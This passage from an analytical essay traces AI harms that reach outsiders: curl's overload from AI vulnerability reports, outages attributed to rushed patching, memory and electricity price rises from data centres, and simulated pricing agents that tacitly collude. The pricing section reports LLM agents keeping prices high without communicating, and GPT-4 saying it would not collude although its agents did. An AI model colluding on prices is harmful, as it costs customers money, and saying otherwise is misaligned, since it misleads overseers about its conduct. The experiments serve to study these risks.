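The better reports brought more work because there were so many of them. In September 2025, curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By May 2026 it received more than one a day. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), Stenberg wrote that about ten a day arrived for several days in October.

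Each report takes hours or days to assess. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that good reports take longer than bad ones. A reader can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to work through a detailed and mostly correct one to decide whether the fault endangers anyone. In *The pressure* (2026), he writes that he spends almost all his days on these reports and that his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

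The team could not ignore the reports because many described real faults, so in October it changed its procedure. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. He conceded that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Some of the harm from the overload therefore fell on curl users who had no part in the reporting.

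Mythos Preview itself caused little of this. Its first scan of curl led to five findings that Anthropic considered confirmed. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Many people were searching curl with other AI tools, and Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. Curl's experience is good evidence of how a large volume of AI findings affects maintainers, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview.

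Anthropic's share grew in November, after curl signed up for OSS Scanner, the company's free service for finding flaws in open-source code. On November 5 the team received a single email with 45 suspected vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. About two weeks later, the team had still not dealt with eleven of the 41 reports that described real faults.

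Stenberg writes that security reports take priority over everything else in the curl project, so a user waiting for an unrelated improvement waits longer. That user may never have heard of Mythos Preview, and is affected only because the same few people handle both requests. A defender of the argument from isolation could call the email an interface between Anthropic and the maintainers, but curl's users received no such email.

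Stenberg's slides name 27 projects besides curl that get too many security reports, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that low-quality reports were mostly going to popular projects, and that maintainers of smaller ones, with fewer people to help, feared they would be next.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

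A simple model of a queue explains how a team can cope for years and then fall behind within weeks. Suppose it can clear an average of 10 reports a week, and an average of *a* reports arrive. Let W be the mean time in weeks between a report's arrival and the moment the team finishes with it. If *a* reports arrive each week and each stays for W weeks, the team has *a*W reports on hand at a typical moment. A new report has to wait for all of those and then for its own turn, at a tenth of a week each:

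W = (*a*W + 1)/10

Solving for W gives

W = 1/(10 − *a*)

At 8 reports a week, W is 1/2, so on average the team finishes a report half a week after it arrives and has four on hand. At 9.5 a week, W is 1/0.5, or two weeks, and the team has 19 on hand. An increase in arrivals of less than a fifth makes each report take four times as long.

When 12 reports arrive each week, the formula no longer applies, because the team never catches up. The backlog grows by about 2 reports a week, reaching about 20 after ten weeks and 100 after a year. A report that arrives at the end of that year waits ten weeks before anyone looks at it.

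The model assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate. The time each report takes varies at random, following an exponential distribution, so most are quick and a few take several times the average. The team handles reports one at a time in order of arrival, always works at the same average speed and never turns a report away. W is a long-run average, so it does not describe the first weeks after a change.

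Most of these assumptions do not hold for real teams. Reports come in bursts, like the 45 in one email, which lengthens delays. Maintainers look at urgent reports first, so the rest wait longer. People can also work longer hours, as Stenberg did, though not indefinitely. And a project can lower its standards for what it will investigate or, as the curl team has done, raise the bar for what it counts as a vulnerability. The figures in the example therefore do not predict delays at curl, but delays generally rise sharply in queues with irregular arrivals as arrivals approach capacity.

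The formula does not include accuracy. A correct report adds as much delay to the queue as a mistaken one if both take equally long to assess. If correct reports take longer, an improvement in quality can lengthen the queue. For example, if the average report takes a third longer than before, the team can clear only 7.5 a week and can no longer keep up with the 8 a week it used to handle comfortably.

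Accuracy helps if it reduces the number of reports. A finder who discards mistakes and duplicates before reporting might send 8 reports a week instead of 12. At curl, however, as the tools improved they also became easier to use, so more people sent reports.

### Whether AI can do the checking too

AI might also do the extra work it produces. A model could sort the reports, test each claim and write the patch. The tools have become better at this during 2026. In February, Stenberg thought AI-written patches were never good. By April, Zemlin reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, had been sceptical but now found some of them "pretty good". In November, several of the patches Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly what the team needed, though most fixes still took human work.

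Stenberg's slides, however, describe the fix as usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Most of the time goes on understanding the report and deciding whether it matters. Models have improved here as well and now often supply a working demonstration of the fault, but they are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. OSS Scanner labelled all 45 of its main findings at curl as vulnerabilities, and the team agreed that five of them were.

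If a model applied its own patches, they would not have to wait for human review, but no person would check them either. The fix suggested in the one completely wrong finding in Anthropic's email would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the finding described. A project that accepted all 45 suggestions automatically would have introduced that vulnerability.

The best evidence that AI can reduce the work comes from companies that repair their own software. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to the fact that companies can change their own code without going through outside volunteers. Staff still have to approve the changes, but the company that benefits from the search also pays for their time.

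Checking before reporting helps too. Cornelißen runs a small AI-based search for flaws in open-source software, which verifies every finding before contacting a maintainer and includes proof in the report. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. This is Cornelißen's own work, and the 15 projects may not be typical, but the rate is far above the 12 per cent for Anthropic's reports. The method works because somebody other than the maintainer spends the time checking, which also keeps the number of reports small.

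### When the reviewers run out of time

Anthropic has more money than any volunteer project but still does not have enough reviewers. By November, outside firms had examined 6,376 of its 37,966 findings, about 17 per cent, and judged 94.2 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and nobody has had time to report some of the flaws it has confirmed.

Anthropic responded in October with an opt-in service. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that OSS Scanner sends participating projects reports that Anthropic's reviewers have not checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models find. The service moves this validation work from Anthropic to the maintainers. Projects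 that join have at least agreed to it, and they hear about serious flaws sooner.

Checking findings can cost far more than searching for them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, at a cost of about $128,000. The half hour is an assumption, and a reviewer could dismiss many findings faster. But even at three minutes each, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

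Security managers notice the same imbalance. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a July survey of more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States. In the survey, 37 per cent said the biggest barrier to making their software supply chains safer was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11 per cent planned to make their next investment in finding more.

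The problem extends beyond security reports to any safeguard that relies on a person checking what an AI system does. When items for approval arrive faster than people can read them, the organisation can let work wait, hire more reviewers, give each item less attention or approve some without looking. The last two weaken the safeguard even if the model and its connections stay the same. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had more material than they could read and left most of it to AI agents.

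An AI system can also use up the attention of reviewers who don't supervise it. The curl team now reviews more AI-assisted code from contributors, on top of the security reports. In October it limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. It also asks people reporting flaws to explain them briefly in their own words, because long AI-written explanations add to the maintainers' work.

### The outages of November 2026

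Once maintainers release a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to install it, and a hurried installation can break something. In November 2026 a series of failures disrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States. Some officials blamed the rushed patching of flaws that AI had found. The evidence for this varies by outage.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports what each organisation said about its own failure. The last column of the table adds what others have said about patching.

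| Organisation and date | Its own explanation | Claimed link to rushed patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 11 | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | None specific to this outage; Microsoft says AI did not cause it |
| Federal Aviation Administration, November 13 | A fault in its network | None specific to this outage |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | A senator's spokesperson and unnamed sources, speaking of banks in general |
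| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | None specific to this outage |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence |

The case for a link is strongest at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, which lost an internal network for classified messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems had failed to restart after patching. The patches fixed flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. This is consistent with the agency's own account, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

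The evidence about the banks is second-hand. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed people familiar with private conversations. They said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini much the same about the NSA and "banking outages" (*A failure of implementation*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase has publicly mentioned only a bug.

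The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them. Patches could still have been responsible, because several organisations may each have broken their own systems while hurrying to install different fixes.

Nothing published connects even the NSA failure to Mythos Preview, and other AI tools also find flaws. The model's effect on workload is better documented. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Mythos had exposed. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. So many patches leave less time to test each one, and some will probably cause failures. But large organisations also had outages before AI found any flaws, and a cluster of outages within one week is weak evidence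 of a common cause.

If the officials are right, the harm passed from a model's findings to overworked technical staff, then to a failed system, and then to a customer who had no connection to the model and could not make a payment. JPMorgan Chase was one of Anthropic's partners, so its staff could use Mythos Preview and see its findings, but its customers had no say in how fast the bank installed the fixes.

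### What the fixes are worth

The flaws were in the software before any model looked for them, and attackers have AI tools too. When maintainers repair a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it on updated machines. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website.

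curl has gained as well, despite the strain. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, praises a security company whose AI tools and skilled staff found 35 vulnerabilities in about a year. In October the project brought a release forward to fix 22 flaws, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, described one as the first of high severity since 2023. Given that all recent reports involved AI, a model probably helped to find it.

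VulnCheck is more skeptical of the benefit. It traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. But the search is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so a successful search would also produce a low number. The benefit can't be judged from this figure without knowing how many of those vulnerabilities attackers would have found on their own.

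Severity is a better guide to whether a report is worth maintainers' time. A critical flaw in a library on billions of devices easily justifies days of work. Many of the reports to curl describe flaws in combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg doubts that fixing them protects anyone. These reports can take as long to assess as serious ones, so as finders work through the important flaws, each new report brings less benefit but takes maintainers about as much time.

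Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the flood to peak and then subside as organisations repair faults that have built up over the years. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to fix a crack. Stenberg also thinks the flood will probably slow eventually, but he expects more reports first. If they are right, the overload is a temporary burden that comes with a lasting improvement. That burden still falls on the maintainers, who are often unpaid and cannot quickly train replacements.

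Finders could reduce the burden on maintainers by limiting how fast they send reports. Anthropic says it decides when to contact maintainers partly by the severity of the flaw and the number of reports they already have. But other companies and individuals searching the same code don't have to do the same, and a project can receive too many reports even if each finder sends only a few. Delaying reports also puts users at risk. While Anthropic held back the 827 serious flaws it had confirmed by May, users kept running the software that contained them, and an attacker with a similar model could have found the same flaws.

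## Pricing algorithms that never communicate: harm through a market

Two shops can set prices with AI agents that share no network connection, files or accounts. The shops still compete for the same customers, and each agent can see the other shop's prices. In experiments, agents in this position have kept prices high without exchanging messages, even though nothing they sold was scarce.

Each shop has an interface with its own customers, because it shows them a price. But if the first shop's agent keeps its price high, the second shop's agent can charge more too, so the first agent harms some people who have never dealt with its shop, through the market they share.

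### Why a seller may not cut its price

Suppose two shops each set a price every day, see what the other charged the day before, and learn which prices are profitable. At the competitive price, each earns, say, 100 a day, and neither could earn more that day by changing only its own price. If one company owned both shops, it would charge the higher monopoly price, and each shop would earn 200.

Now suppose both charge a little less than the monopoly price and earn 180 each. One seller could cut its price, take customers from the other and earn 220 for a day. If the other then returns to the competitive price for good, the first seller has gained 40 once and loses 80 on every later day. Let δ be the value to a seller today of one unit of profit tomorrow. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show in a simple model that the high price can last if, for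 both sellers,

δ ≥ (220 − 180)/(220 − 100) = 1/3

Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover this.

Researchers often measure the result by how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

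In the example, Δ = (180 − 100)/(200 − 100) = 0.8. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. Δ measures the sellers' gain, which can be smaller than the customers' loss because some customers stop buying when the price rises.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover tacit collusion by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table has an entry for every price the program could charge next, given the two prices from the round before. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program usually chooses the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries one at random, less often as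 time goes on. After each round it updates the entry it used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry for next round)

Here α sets the speed of learning. Since the update includes the value expected from the next round, the entry for a price cut falls if the rival tends to respond with a low price.

Across a wide range of settings, Δ settled between 0.7 and 0.9. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the other program dropped to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off.

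The programs priced almost competitively when they could not remember past prices or were set to maximize only immediate profit. This is good evidence that the high prices were not just a failure to learn. The programs kept prices high when they could respond to each other's price cuts and their objective included future profit.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer.

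The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Average profit with the second was 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly, so Δ was about 0.55. The statement in the second version was not new information to the agents, since agents given the first version answered yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more.

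Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, with a production cost of 1. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced prices, but the effect was small compared with the gap of at least 0.2 between the agents' usual prices and the competitive price of 1.47.

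Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make collusion less attractive, but it hardly changed prices. It also made them more likely to write about price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, or 22 per cent above the competitive level. Average profit was 27.19, which gives

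Δ = (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43

This is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions, so more capable models do not necessarily collude more. Customers still paid considerably more than they would have under competition.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market in which collusion should be harder, because the products are identical and whoever charges less gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full price history still kept prices high, leaving customers only 15 per cent of the total benefit from trade. The researchers then hid the rival's prices, gave agents only summaries of their own results and let agents revise their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and customers received 95 per cent of the benefit.

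Most of these tests used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, two agents charged the highest allowed price in almost every round.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different goods, without communicating directly.

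### Trading algorithms

A similar problem can arise among investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. The traders are Q-learning programs in a repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game (Yang, 2025, slides about the paper). A trader that buys heavily pushes the price up and reveals its private information. The informed traders can therefore earn more as a group if each trades less, though each could gain individually by trading more.

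The programs learned to earn more than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent". Fair Observer summarises two ways this happened. In one, the programs use the market price to detect when one of them has traded too aggressively, and they punish it. In the other, the programs make the same errors in learning, which keeps profits high without any punishment. In both cases, other investors lose and the market price reflects the asset's value less accurately.

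The argument about isolation depends only on whether outsiders end up worse off, not on whether the pricing counts as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot exist without agreement or intent. That objection to the word is reasonable and could matter in court.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. A station might have adopted the software because its business was already changing. To isolate the software's effect, the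 researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which individual stations do not control.

After stations adopted pricing algorithms, their margins (price minus costs) rose, but only at stations with a local competitor. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the algorithms. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the increase at 28 per cent in those areas and 9 per cent across all stations with competitors.

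Weaker competition fits this pattern better than the idea that the software simply helped each station find a better price. If that were all it did, stations without competitors should also have gained, and so should a station that adopted the software when its only rival did not.

But the researchers inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, and could not inspect the software itself. Two stations might have bought it from the same company, which could have coordinated their prices, giving them a connection besides the market. The researchers also assumed that a brand's decision to adopt affected margins only through the software, but a brand might have changed its strategy in other ways at the same time. In their summary, Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write only that the software "may have softened competition".

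### Slow learning, new sellers and mixed software

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their programs learn slowly. At typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than a year and a half at one round a minute. Each program also learned to cooperate with one particular partner. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

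Language models start with some knowledge of markets, so slow learning is much less of an obstacle for them. Keppo and colleagues tested agents based on a fairly small DeepSeek model. Pairs of identical agents settled after 195 rounds on average, at a price 22 per cent above the competitive level. A monopolist would have charged about 31 per cent above that level.

But real sellers are rarely identical, and several differences between the agents weakened the effect. When the researchers told one agent to pursue only immediate profit, the increase fell to 10 per cent. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, it fell to 7 per cent. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable price, and the increase was between 2 and 8 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the increase, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

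Differences between the agents protected customers less when Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. Two identical agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive level. That is more than a monopolist would charge, so the agents also cost their own sellers some profit. When one agent could not see the other's prices, prices were still 42 per cent above the competitive level.

More sellers should make collusion harder, and Keppo and colleagues report that the increase shrank to 11 per cent with four sellers and 3 per cent with five. But they measured every group against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price itself falls as sellers enter. In their market it is

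p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

where s is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller. With two sellers s is about 0.47, which gives $1.47. With five it is about 0.20, which gives $1.31. The table compares each group with the competitive price for its own size.

| Sellers | Price the agents charged | Competitive price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
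| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three would have charged. Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but they stayed well above the competitive level. The five sellers never settled on a price, so the five-seller figure is the lowest price at the end of each run, averaged over the runs. Calvano and colleagues found something similar with Q-learning, where Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random, Δ fell below 0.6.

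The choice of algorithm may matter more than the number of sellers. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in their market with identical products. When one algorithm that often kept prices high is excluded, 20 of the 21 possible pairings ended at competitive prices. Calvano's Q-learning programs had kept Δ above 0.77 even when products were identical, so that result does not hold for learning algorithms in general. One algorithm that learned from its rival's prices also prevented a language model from keeping prices high. It stayed just below the model's price until the model stopped pricing high, and both prices fell.

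All the simulated markets leave out much of what real sellers face. Calvano and colleagues point out that a real competitor might cut its price because its costs have fallen. A program that misclassified this as an attempt to take its customers could start a price war. The German study is some evidence that pricing software can weaken competition despite such complications, but it covers software from about 2017. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist.

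### When the price is the signal

Stricter sandboxes would not have lowered these agents' prices. Fish and colleagues had already closed every connection between the agents except the prices themselves, which were enough to sustain the high prices. A rival can infer from a price cut that a seller is trying to win its customers, and from a return to the old price that the seller has stopped. Lampson's confined program could likewise signal through the load on a machine. An operator can disguise that load, but a shop cannot disguise its prices from competitors because its customers need to see them.

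Complete separation would also be undesirable, because the connection between sellers that makes tacit collusion possible also lets customers benefit from competition. Under noninterference, nothing one seller did could affect another, so a seller could not win customers from its rivals by charging less, and the rivals would have no reason to lower their own prices.

A platform or regulator could still limit what each agent learns about the others. In Keppo and colleagues' model, let ρ be the probability that a seller notices its rival's price cut. With the profits from the earlier example, the high price can last if

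δ ≥ 40/(40 + 80ρ)

δ must be at least 1/3 if sellers notice every cut, and at least 2/3 if they notice one in four. If they never notice, δ would have to be 1, meaning that a seller valued tomorrow's profit as much as today's, which the model does not allow.

A seller can often detect a rival's price cut without seeing the price, because its own sales drop. Bichler and colleagues scored prices on a scale similar to Δ and found that hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score when both agents were of the same kind. But in a market with two different kinds of agent, one that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The average score was 0.26, against 0.36 when both agents could see prices, and both were well above the competitive range. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

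A model's answer about whether it will collude may not match how it sets prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would collude, it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments. An explicit instruction worked better. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it, close to the cost of production. But sellers have little reason to use this instruction, because they would earn almost nothing, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether they were using it.

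## Memory chips and electricity: harm through scarce supplies

The pricing agents set high prices themselves, but an AI system can also raise prices without selling anything, because its developer has to buy chips and electricity to run it. Even if the developer seals the model in a building with no network connection and destroys all its output unread, the building still contains memory chips that a laptop maker wanted and draws power from a grid that also supplies homes.

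One such data centre has little effect, but since 2025 companies have been building them fast enough to affect the price of memory worldwide and of electricity in parts of the United States.

### How extra demand raises a price

How much a price rises depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to the rise. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The size of the elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise.

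Suppose newcomers want an extra amount equal to x per cent of the market, whatever it costs. If the price rises by p per cent, producers make S × p per cent more and existing buyers take D × p per cent less. Together these have to free enough for the newcomers, so Sp + Dp = x, which gives

p = x/(S + D)

If x is 10, S is 0.1 and D is 0.2, the price rises by 10/0.3, or about 33 per cent. Producers add 3.3 per cent to the supply. Existing buyers give up the other 6.7 per cent but spend about 24 per cent more in total.

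The formula is approximate and works best for small changes. Both elasticities usually grow over time, as factories open and buyers find substitutes. If they reached 1 and 0.5, the same extra demand would raise the price by only about 7 per cent.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones. Data centres buy ordinary DRAM for their servers. They also buy high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed close to an AI processor, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and factory space they use for one kind of DRAM is not available for another.

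In May 2025, when the chip designer Nvidia began negotiating its supplies for 2026, buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers. That began to change in the third quarter, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Companies installed AI servers faster than expected and the large cloud companies stockpiled server memory, and a general shortage followed.

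TrendForce repeatedly raised its forecasts of contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. It first expected prices of conventional DRAM, which excludes high-bandwidth memory, to rise by 8 to 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. In October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised this to 18 to 23 per cent. By late November the forecast was 45 to 50 per cent, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent. The midpoints of the last two forecasts imply that prices almost tripled in six months.

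Price increases then slowed, but prices were already very high. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast increases of 10 to 15 per cent for the last quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent. Average revenue per unit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69/1.04). Some of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but supply clearly responded very little.

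The shortage also affected people who were not buying anything for AI. By June it had spread from high-bandwidth memory to virtually every type of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026). Older chips became more expensive too, which affected makers of PCs, networking equipment and industrial devices. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that PC and smartphone customers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

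Small buyers had less protection than large ones. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) found in December that the biggest cloud companies and the leading PC and phone brands had steady stocks, while firms that assemble memory modules or build servers for businesses faced severe shortages. Several American cloud companies had also signed multi-year agreements that restrict price increases. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that such deals now cover up to 70 per cent of manufacturers' capacity.

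These agreements may encourage manufacturers to build factories, but until the factories open, the agreements concentrate the shortage on buyers who don't have them. They partly protect the cloud companies, whose orders helped to cause the shortage. Suppose manufacturers make 100 units and have promised 70 to contract customers. If output falls to 90, the other buyers' share falls from 30 units to 20, a loss of a third.

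AI demand is only part of the explanation, because manufacturers also restricted supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites unnamed industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. The timing and pattern of orders are good evidence that AI data centres drove the shortage, but the published prices do not separate their effect from that of the manufacturers' supply restrictions.

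### How PJM buys electricity capacity

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Besides energy, it buys capacity, a power station's promise to be available in a future year. The station receives a capacity payment whether or not PJM needs its electricity on a given day.

PJM forecasts peak demand, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve. Sellers offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Apart from local differences, every accepted seller gets the same price. When a higher demand forecast raises that price, customers pay more for all the capacity, including capacity that sellers offered for less.

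The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data centre figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks whether PJM's markets are competitive.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Data centres in the demand forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
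| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

The last three prices were at or near a cap that resulted from an agreement between PJM and the governor of Pennsylvania. PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72 in most of the region if sellers had made the same offers.

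Supply hardly responded to the higher prices. New power stations and upgrades to old ones provided only about 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in the latest auction, or less than 0.4 per cent. PJM held the auction 23 months before the year of supply begins, which leaves little time to build anything. It bought 6,831 megawatts less than its target. PJM says the shortfall does not necessarily mean that it will fail to meet demand, but it would have to operate with smaller reserves and more risk.

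### What the market monitor attributes to data centres

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centres by calculating what each auction would have cost without them in the demand forecast. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, or 38 per cent. Over four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 per cent of the total. In the first half of 2026, the resulting increase in capacity charges added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour, bringing it to $114.50. Joseph Bowring, who heads the company, says in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs.

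Only part of the $6.3 billion is a cost of AI to households, because data centres also run websites and ordinary business software, and they pay capacity charges themselves. They make up about 13 per cent of forecast peak demand, so if they all open and pay in proportion, they will contribute about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay about $4.2 billion more than without data centres. PJM adds that some electricity suppliers own power stations or have fixed contracts, so they do not pay the auction price. The effect on household bills also depends on utilities and state regulators.

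Others put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own energy model. PJM itself concluded in a May report that its current auction design cannot secure enough supply, according to State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The biggest jump in price also came in 2025/26, when PJM changed how it rates power stations' reliability, which reduced the capacity they could sell.

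These criticisms are compatible with the monitor's estimate. When supply is tight, correcting PJM's model might lower the price a great deal, and so might removing the data centres. If researchers estimated each effect separately, the two could add up to more than the whole price increase. The monitor estimated how much customers would have saved without data centres under PJM's actual rules, including their flaws.

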